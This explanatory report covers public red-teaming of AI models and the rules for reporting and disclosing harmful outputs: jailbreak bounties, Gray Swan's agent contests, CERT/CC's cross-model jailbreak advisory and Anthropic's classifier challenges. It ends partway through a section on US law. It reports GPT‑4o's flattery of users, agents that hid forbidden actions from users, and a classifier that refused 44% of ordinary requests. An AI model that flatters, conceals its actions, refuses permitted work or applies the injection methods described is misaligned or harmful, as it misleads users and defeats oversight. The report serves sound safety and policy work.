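# Public testing of AI models at launch, and the rules for reporting and disclosing harmful outputs

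## What the public finds after release, and what software security offers for handling it

In public testing, people outside the company that built an AI model look for its failures, mostly after release, when anyone can use the model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and urge them into impulsive acts. The update had done well in the company's own tests, but the company began to withdraw it three days later. Someone has to receive reports of such failures, repair the model and decide what to make public. AI companies have few settled rules for this work, and many of the rules they do have come from software security, a field with decades of practice in handling bug reports from outsiders.

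### Why release turns up more than testing does

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed testing. It did well on prepared test questions and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The company relied on the positive results and released the update. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users, and this problem didn't involve one.

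Some failures appear only after release, partly because the public sends a model far more requests than testers do. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same request can get a harmless answer a thousand times and a dangerous one the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a given request produces a given behaviour. If that chance is p, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, a thousand test runs have about a 0.1% chance of showing the behaviour, while a billion such requests from the public would produce it about a thousand times.

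Real requests also differ in p, and a larger crowd is more likely to include someone whose wording is unusually likely to elicit the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of requests, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. The method needs a target behaviour, so OpenAI could not have used it to predict sycophancy unless somebody had first thought to measure it.

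ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. These users did things that testers had not. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) write that most red-teaming (trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails) is done only in English. They also criticize it for examining the model alone and neglecting the products built around it. People use Anthropic's model Claude, for example, through a website, a programming interface and other companies' tools, in several versions and modes.

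Users' motives vary just as much. OpenAI found that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. By contrast, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to get past models' safeguards.

Members of the public also talk to models for longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The company later said an updated model was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which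 still leaves room for failures in up to one in twenty of them. In May 2026 OpenAI was still working on the problem, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further updates for risk that emerges over time.

Even a small release can expose problems that tests miss. In 2026 OpenAI described limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. It concluded that the conditions models face in testing "will never perfectly match those they encounter in actual use".

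### What to call the failures

Reporting forms sort failures by type, so the names have practical consequences. Four of the definitions below (flaw, incident, hazard and vulnerability) follow *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 reporting systems and then built a new one.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and draws out behaviour they were meant to block | A pupil finds a wording that makes a homework chatbot write the insults it normally refuses to write |
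| Universal jailbreak | One jailbreak technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests | The same wording also gets the chatbot to write scam emails and drug recipes |
| Harmful output | Something a model produces that can hurt people or breaks its developer's policy, whether or not anyone tried to provoke it | A chatbot tells a user with chest pain to wait until Monday |
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a policy on the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system | A recipe assistant often ignores the allergies in a user's profile, against its maker's rules |
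| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a safety engineer's word | A school kitchen plans its lunches with that assistant, and nobody checks the menus |
| Incident | A real event in which an AI system led to harm, loss or a policy violation | A child with a nut allergy eats one of the lunches and falls ill |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a security professional's word, used for threats to software | A stranger can get the assistant to reveal another user's home address |

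Longpre and colleagues' list defines hazard and vulnerability in the same words. The difference is in who uses each term. A security professional usually has an attacker in mind, but a safety engineer may not. Flaw is the broadest term, and it comes from security. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software bugs, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopted this definition for machine learning. The newer definition of a flaw keeps that wording and widens the policy to cover safety and other unwanted effects.

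GPT‑4o flattered people without being tricked into it, which makes reporting its failure different from reporting a jailbreak. A person who reports a jailbreak set out to defeat the safeguards, knows which wording worked and can usually repeat it. The harm is mostly what a malicious person could later do with the technique, so the company needs to know the technique and has good reason to want it kept quiet for a while.

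A user who got bad medical advice has no technique to report. The harm may already have happened, and the user may not know that anything went wrong. The company needs to learn what the model told the person, how long the conversation had run, and what the person did next. A single report may mean little until the company has many similar ones. Secrecy is also less useful here, because people are running into the failure anyway and a warning could protect them.

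The reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built asks near the start whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers, which are both yes for some flaws, determine which questions follow.

### How software security handles a bug

A company that wants to hear about bugs in its software publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy, a page that explains where to send a report and how to behave while looking for problems. *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), starts with a dedicated email address or web form, so that the report reaches someone who can help fix the issue. A disclosure policy need not offer money. The NCSC's policy for its own websites thanks people who report problems but rules out payment. A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for reports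 of flaws that fall within stated rules.

Suppose a researcher finds that a deliberately corrupted image crashes a photo viewer and lets the image's creator run code on the victim's computer. On day 0, the researcher sends the viewer's developer the image, the program's version number and the steps that cause the crash. The developer's staff reproduce the crash and accept the report.

The bug then gets a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone discussing it means the same bug. It also gets a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on fixed questions such as whether an attacker can reach the bug over the internet and how much the attacker could then read or destroy. The maker releases a patch on day 47.

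The researcher has kept quiet under coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. The delay is limited, commonly to 90 days, because a maker with no deadline could leave the bug unrepaired for years while attackers found it for themselves. Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters, adopted a *90+30 policy* in 2021 that gave makers 90 days to patch a bug and users 30 days after the patch to install it. A bug patched on day 47 therefore became public on day 77. A bug still unpatched on day 90 generally became public then.

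If the maker does not answer, or if many other programs contain the same faulty code, the researcher can turn to a coordination centre such as CERT/CC, which has done this work since 1988. It receives reports, finds the affected companies, coordinates the fixes and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. It can also issue CVE identifiers, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes.

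Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter because of AI. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero had dropped the 90+30 rule on 13 November 2026, because language models help attackers find bugs sooner and work out almost at once what a patch fixes. Project Zero now publishes details 90 days after reporting a bug, whether or not a patch exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The change is meant to make software makers work faster. Under the 30-day limit, the photo viewer's bug would become public 17 days before its patch unless the maker sped up.

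Anthropic will adopt a 30-day limit a year sooner, on 1 January 2027. According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity bugs and 45 for the rest, and it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a response. These limits apply to bugs that Anthropic finds in other people's software, not to repairs to Claude.

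The two policies differ on severity. Anthropic gives makers less time for the worst bugs. Silvanovich argues that severity is a poor guide to timing because it affects how much damage a bug can do, not how likely attackers are to find it.

### Where a model differs from software

In 2025 the NCSC and Britain's AI Security Institute welcomed the use of disclosure programmes for AI safeguards, in a post the institute titled *From bugs to bypasses*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists questions they left open, including how to mitigate a weakness in a safeguard, how to handle an attack that transfers between models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use. These questions arise from five differences between a model failure and a software bug.

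The damaged photo crashes the viewer every time, but a model's behaviour varies from run to run, which makes it harder for staff to confirm a report by reproducing it. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 200 runs, an employee who tries it ten times has about a 95% chance of seeing nothing and may close the report as invalid. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* therefore recommends that reports on outputs include how often the bad output appears. Staff have the same problem when they test a fix, because 300 clean runs in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

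A failure in an AI model often has no complete patch, so it is unclear when the waiting period in coordinated disclosure should end. A software patch can close the particular path an attacker used, but more training or a better safety classifier (a separate, smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it judges dangerous) makes a model's failure rarer without showing that it is gone. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that the AI Security Institute found every system it tested vulnerable to some form of bypass.

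Developers and researchers disagree about how long repairs take. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right if blocking a known technique is quick but making a model hard to jailbreak at all is slow. Software repairs are disputed too. Project Zero often had to argue with software makers over whether a bug was fixed, and its new policy no longer depends on whether it was. Developers that run a model on their own servers have one advantage, which is that users have nothing to install. OpenAI took about a day to return fully to the older GPT‑4o.

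If one technique works on several companies' models, a report to a single company leaves the others exposed. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described one jailbreak that affected eight companies' services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a second that affected seven of the eight. Each jailbreak used almost the same wording on every service it affected. CERT/CC rated them as low in severity on their own but thought their reach made an attack more likely. It notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April, so most of the companies had 50 days' notice and X had 17.

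Software products also share bugs, which is partly why coordination centres exist. A centre can often trace a bug to a shared component and list the products that contain it. But two models built separately may share a weakness with no common component to trace, so the only way to learn which models are vulnerable to a technique is to try it on each.

The evidence may itself be dangerous or illegal. Good practice in software is to send the maker everything needed to repeat the problem, and the damaged photo harms nobody while it sits in a staff inbox. But a report on a chemical-weapons jailbreak that includes the model's full answer may contain instructions for making the weapon. With sexual images of children, real or synthetic, a reporter who follows the usual practice can commit a crime by possessing the evidence or sending it to the company, whatever their intentions. Longpre and colleagues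 found that few of the reporting systems they surveyed offered any guidance on such cases.

Finally, whether an output is a flaw depends on the company's policy. This complicates the first decision in triage (sorting incoming reports by validity and urgency and sending each to someone who can act), which is whether a report is valid. A software bug that lets a stranger's photo take over a computer is a flaw regardless of the company's rules, but flattery may not be. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, so the flattering answers produced by the April 2025 update broke a written rule. At a company without such a document, the same answers might have passed for a friendly style.

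Policies also differ on what counts as reportable. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) drew 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from vendors' disclosure policies. Attacks on the model itself, such as poisoning its training data or extracting a copy of it, were eligible for reporting more than 80% of the time, but failures in user-facing features were eligible less consistently.

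DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, told CERT/CC that it would keep improving its safeguards after a jailbreak worked on eight services. But it called the finding a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The published note names DeepSeek among the affected services but also lists its status as "Not Affected".

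## Paying outsiders to look: contests and bounties

A company can pay people to look for its model's failures instead of waiting for users to run into them. Some companies do this through bug bounties, and others through contests, which run for a fixed period and split prizes among the best performers. Both kinds of programme vary in who may take part, when the testing happens, how many models it covers, what counts as success, how much finders earn and what they may say afterwards.

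### Open to everyone or by invitation

An early large trial, at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, was open to almost anyone. There, 2,244 people tested language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. That is about 74 messages per person. Winners received a graphics card, and contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. This time limit left little opportunity to develop a difficult attack. The tasks went well beyond security and included false information, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

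*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller, closed and much longer test that Anthropic ran in 2024. It tested a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, hosted the programme. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

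Anthropic offered testers up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer the same ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in detail. Nobody succeeded in two months and more than 3,000 hours of testing. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, nearly all for partial successes.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic opened a jailbreaking demo to the public, and 13,960 people attempted its eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) focuses on the 339 who got past at least one question, who held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four teams did on the sixth and seventh. One team used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another team's technique to be borderline universal. The other two used several separate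 jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four teams shared $55,000.

The demo reached more people than the closed test, but other differences may also explain why it succeeded where the closed test had failed. The questions differed, and Anthropic had been revising its classifiers in the meantime. An automatic grader also told demo users immediately whether an answer counted, while most testers in the closed programme got one round of feedback and one retry.

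A better argument for openness is that nobody knows in advance who will be good at red teaming. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on the original Arena, the company's public contest site, was a lawyer from Melbourne. A company that picked testers by their record in computer security might never have invited that person.

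Invitation-only programs suit testing that needs supervision. When Anthropic opened another closed bounty in May 2025, it explained that a small group would let it answer submissions quickly (Anthropic, 2025). Vetting also matters when the material is dangerous. Gray Swan uses only models with safeguards in its public contests. It sometimes offers models without safeguards in private contests, but only to vetted people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

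### Which models, and when

Testing before release gives a company time to fix flaws before the public can exploit them. Anthropic's May 2025 bounty offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers that it had not yet deployed. The programme closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved its participants to a new one covering Claude Opus 4.

Testing after release has the advantage of covering the product people use. OpenAI announced its first biology bounty on 17 July 2025, when ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks by itself, was already public. Bounty testing began on 29 July, at least 12 days after the public got access. Companies can narrow the gap by testing both before and after release. Anthropic's current programme gives testers free access to a copy of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers as the live version.

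Most bounties cover a single company's products, so it is clear who should fix the problems they uncover. Contests can compare models from many companies. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran one on AI agents, systems that use tools to read email, make purchases or run code. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, competing for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Several of the models were unreleased, so such contests can also test models before launch.

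Attackers succeeded most often with indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. It worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly into the chat.

Gray Swan concealed the models' names, so participants could not single out a famous target, which makes the comparison between companies fairer. In a smaller follow-up, 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so the gap probably isn't due to some models drawing more attackers than others.

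They then replayed the successful attacks on the other models, and those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. A bounty limited to one company's model could not have shown that. The percentages don't apply directly to real use, because contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to trigger.

DEF CON's 2024 event dropped the earlier format of testing many models and had participants file reports on flaws in just one, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024). The organizers gave up breadth so that participants could practice writing reports a developer could use.

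Gray Swan's follow-up became a regular event, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026 the company relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, a three-week challenge called IPI Black with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for it. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), contestants attacked production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. That partly answers the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues that red-teaming examines models and neglects the products around them.

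Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The new Arena therefore offers beginner exercises and training certificates.

### What counts as success

The closed tests pay for universal jailbreaks because someone without training needs many correct answers in a row to complete a dangerous project, and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps, and a jailbreak gives a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues made a calculation of this kind, taking the 60% from their most successful tester, and warned that it was only an illustration. An attacker who can ask the same question many times, or check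 the answers elsewhere, would do better.

Under this strict standard, the closed test found no universal jailbreak, but the classifiers still let some answers through. Anthropic counted an answer if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. By that measure, nine of the 113 reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions. When Anthropic required the full level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

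Long technical answers are difficult to grade. Many of the best-scoring reports earned their scores by exploiting the scoring rules, and Sharma and colleagues thought much of the information obtained was less useful than the scores suggested. In the public demo, Claude graded the submissions but refused to grade about 1% of them overall and 10% for the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that better grading would have changed 0.26% of all results.

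An agent's failure is easier to check because it is an action. In the follow-up contest, a program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden purchase or deleted the file. In most scenarios, an AI judge then checked whether the agent's final message hid this from the user.

DEF CON's 2024 event used a broader standard. Participants looked for flaws missing from the model card, the developer's description of what a model is meant to do and how well it does it. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, the organizers wanted major flaws rather than one-off jailbreaks. This standard can reward someone for showing that a model treats a group of users badly, which a list of ten weapons questions could not.

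### What 3,000 hours without a success can show

Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort in their closed test at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. "Over 3,000 hours" is a cautious figure based on the low end of that range.

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which finding none has a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. If testers find none in 3,000 hours, the bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out a rate that high.

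The public can spend far more than a thousand hours trying to break a chatbot. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users (the April 2025 figure) spent an hour a week on it, that would total 5,000 hours a week. A thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak is compatible with a rate of about one per 1,000 hours, or about five in the first week of public use. Even at one per 10,000 hours, the chance of at least one would be 39% in the first week and 86% within four weeks. One may be enough to cause trouble, because the person who finds it can post it for others to copy.

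The February 2025 demo was consistent with the bound. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, participants would have found 3.7 on average in the demo's 3,700 hours, and they found one.

The rule treats every hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak, but testers vary widely in skill. Of the 13,960 people who tried the demo, about one in 40 passed at least one question, and only four teams passed all eight. In the follow-up contest on agents, Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of those groups each came from one person. If only 300 of the 3,000 hours had come from people skilled enough to succeed, the bound for those people would be one jailbreak per 100 hours.

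Attempts aren't independent either, since testers learn from their failures and from each other. All four successes in the demo came in the last two of its seven days. If each had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of that would be (2/7)⁴, about 0.7%. Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day, which may partly explain the timing, since the prizes could have brought in more effort later. In the agent contest, by contrast, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, although some models began to fail faster once somebody had found a technique that others could reuse.

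The system being tested also changes. The prototype had a clean record in the closed test, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for Anthropic to sell it as a commercial product. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but it had not gone through those 3,000 hours of testing.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a more robust design that the company has built since. Testers spent 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, which is weaker than the bound for the old prototype, even though the new system is probably better.

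One disputed report in the closed test seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Leaving the report out makes sense for judging the classifier, but it wouldn't have mattered to an attacker which part of the system had failed. Counting the report as one success in 3,000 hours raises the 95% bound to about one per 630 hours.

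In some ways, the demo made the system look easier to break than it would be in practice. Testers knew how the system was built and got feedback on which answers counted, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. A company can also watch for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and can update the classifiers when someone gets past them. Anthropic deliberately did not update them during the demo.

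### Which failures companies pay for

OpenAI was sceptical of paying for model failures at first. When it opened a security bounty in 2023, it sent reports about model safety to a separate form because such problems were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI has since made an exception for universal jailbreaks in biology.

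OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all ten questions about biological and chemical threats with a single prompt, starting from an empty chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept these terms but also required that the prompt not set off the company's moderation system. The next round, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), cut the questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the series into a standing private programme and doubled the top reward without explaining the increase.

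| OpenAI biology bounty | Model | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT‑5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT‑5.5 in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000 |
| From July 2026 | GPT‑5.6, with GPT‑5.5 until 27 July | A set challenge | $50,000 |

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't qualify as security bugs (OpenAI, 2026). Its scope includes agents that outsiders can hijack, leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways around account bans. The reporter Tom Quinn put the top reward at $7,500. Ordinary jailbreaks are still out of scope, and OpenAI gives rude language and easily searchable information as examples of results it won't pay for.

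An attack that hijacks an agent counts only if it works at least half the time. This rule spares staff from chasing rare failures, but it also excludes attacks that could do harm at scale, because an attacker who can place hidden text in front of thousands of agents doesn't need it to work on most of them.

Anthropic's rules are similar to those of OpenAI's private programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic alone decides the amount, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

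Google does not pay for jailbreaks. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who performs it, which makes its impact hard to judge. Google rewards the first person to report a bug, but it's hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible. Instead, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study the problem.

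Google kept the exclusion when it opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, users should report harmful content through the feedback tools in its products. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude harmful uses that are already possible with other tools.

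Google's argument about impact is strong for rude jokes but weak for weapons, where the victims are people outside the session. The other two objections are practical problems, which the biology bounties avoid by being narrow. A fixed list of questions lets organizers tell who succeeded first. Paying only for techniques that work on the whole list keeps the number of payable jailbreaks small, however many jailbreaks exist. This approach doesn't help with most other failures, because few of them have such a clear test of success.

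Most AI companies don't pay for jailbreaks. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, researchers at the University of Edinburgh searched for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies from product lists kept by the market analyst Gartner. They categorized the contents of the 168 policies they found, traced past versions of those that mentioned AI, and compared the policies with 320 real incidents and 260 academic articles.

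The study found that 40% of the companies ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no public channel. Only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among those that took a position on jailbreaks, three accepted reports and eight did not. For harmful or insecure output, ten accepted reports and twelve did not. For hallucinations, where a model makes things up, one accepted reports and six did not.

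The companies' reasons for excluding AI problems resemble Google's. Eight wanted proof of real impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Five said they could not reliably reproduce such failures, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two, including OpenAI, argued that there was nothing to patch directly.

These counts cover written policies up to August 2025, before OpenAI's safety bounty and Google's AI bounty began. Companies can be more generous in practice. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI.

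### Whether bounties underpay

The prizes are small relative to the work involved. The four winning teams in Anthropic's demo shared $55,000, and the 339 people counted as serious participants spent about 3,700 hours, so the prizes averaged about $15 an hour. Including everyone who tried lowers the average to $5.50 at most. About 335 of the 339 serious participants earned nothing. Pay in the closed test averaged about $20 an hour, with a range of $13 to $29 because the hours are uncertain. Gray Swan's 2025 contest and its smaller follow-up both paid an average of about $86 per participant.

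If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find, as it did in the demo, OpenAI's $50,000 reward works out to about $13.50 an hour and Anthropic's $35,000 to about $9.50. A skilled tester should need far fewer hours, but every improvement in the safeguards lowers the hourly pay. To keep it steady, a company would have to raise its rewards as its models got harder to break.

Software bugs can pay more than a universal biology jailbreak. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, and an exceptional critical finding can now earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). But an ordinary critical bug in a main product earns up to $30,000, so the jailbreak still pays more than most serious security bugs. The Edinburgh study also found no general tendency to pay less for AI problems. Of 33 bounties with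 published prices for AI problems, 20 paid the same as for ordinary bugs, nine paid more than for most bugs of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more than the top price for an ordinary bug.

People also test models for reasons other than money. Thousands attacked Anthropic's demo, which offered no prize for its first two days, and DEF CON drew its crowd with a graphics card as a prize. Enthusiasm may be enough for a week-long event, but it's a weaker basis for a standing programme that depends on a few experts coming back every time the model changes.

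### Whether bounties buy silence

Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the 2025 rounds and the April 2026 round, it covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants reveal that its programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, the names of other participants, or any jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever participants submit.

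By contrast, Brown and Jaycox describe Google's position as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google requires reasonable notice and time for a repair before it pays a reward, but doesn't try to control what the finder publishes afterwards. It can allow this partly because it excludes the most dangerous material. Publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous, and a repair may not block every variant of it. Joining a private bounty is also voluntary.

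Still, the agreements restrict more than safety requires. Publishing the number of universal jailbreaks found in a year, or how long each took to fix, would not help attackers. Yet a tester who signed OpenAI's terms could not reveal either, so only the company can decide whether to publish them. Anthropic did publish detailed results from its closed test and its demo, including the universal jailbreak that beat its classifiers, so a company can keep techniques secret and still report outcomes.

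The terms can also keep testers from warning other developers. A tester under Anthropic's agreement who finds a technique that also works on ChatGPT needs permission to tell OpenAI. Gray Swan's contests handle this better. Dziemian and colleagues published the attacks' success rates, sent each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. They publicly released only 95 attacks, all against Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, and none of the 95 worked on any closed model.

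### Whether bounties miss harm to ordinary users

Content safety problems such as discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents in the Edinburgh study, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them under their disclosure policies. The incidents came from a public database that relies heavily on news coverage, so 41% may be too high, though the gap would remain even if the true share were much lower.

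Bounties protect ordinary users from some harms. OpenAI and Google both pay for reports of attacks that leak users' data, such as a hidden instruction that makes an agent send someone's private files to a stranger. Their bounties mostly don't cover harm that involves no attacker, such as harm from the flattering version of GPT‑4o.

OpenAI's safety bounty may pay for such flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report on GPT‑4o's flattery might have met the second condition, since OpenAI could and did restore the older model. It would have been harder to show that a handful of overly kind answers led directly to harm.

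Google replies that a bounty is the wrong tool for content problems, which seems right for gradual harms. A bounty pays the first person to report a failure, while a problem like flattery shows up only across many reports. Paying for every bad answer would also encourage people to provoke bad answers. The Edinburgh researchers recommend separate channels for safety reports, monitoring of trends, and sharing the data with outside researchers. They don't ask companies to include these harms in their bounty programs.

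Contests are more flexible. DEF CON's 2023 tasks included misinformation and privacy, and the travel company Skyscanner gives bounty hunters a sample query for testing its AI for bias. But both rely on someone choosing the harm beforehand.

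## Protecting people who test in good faith

Someone who joins a bounty has the company's permission to attack its model, but most people who run into failures have no such permission. Suppose a user sees a chatbot explain how to make a poison and sends it 50 similar requests to learn how often that happens. Those requests probably break the terms of service the user agreed to when opening the account. The company can close the account, and in some cases it could sue.

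*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. Companies write these terms to deter malicious users, but good-faith testers have to send the same prompts. Closing a researcher's account also does more damage to research on AI than to research on a search engine, which anyone can use without logging in. Researchers can't see what a model tells other people, so without an account they have little left to study.

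### What US law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. On a broad reading, anyone who broke a website's terms of service would commit a federal crime.

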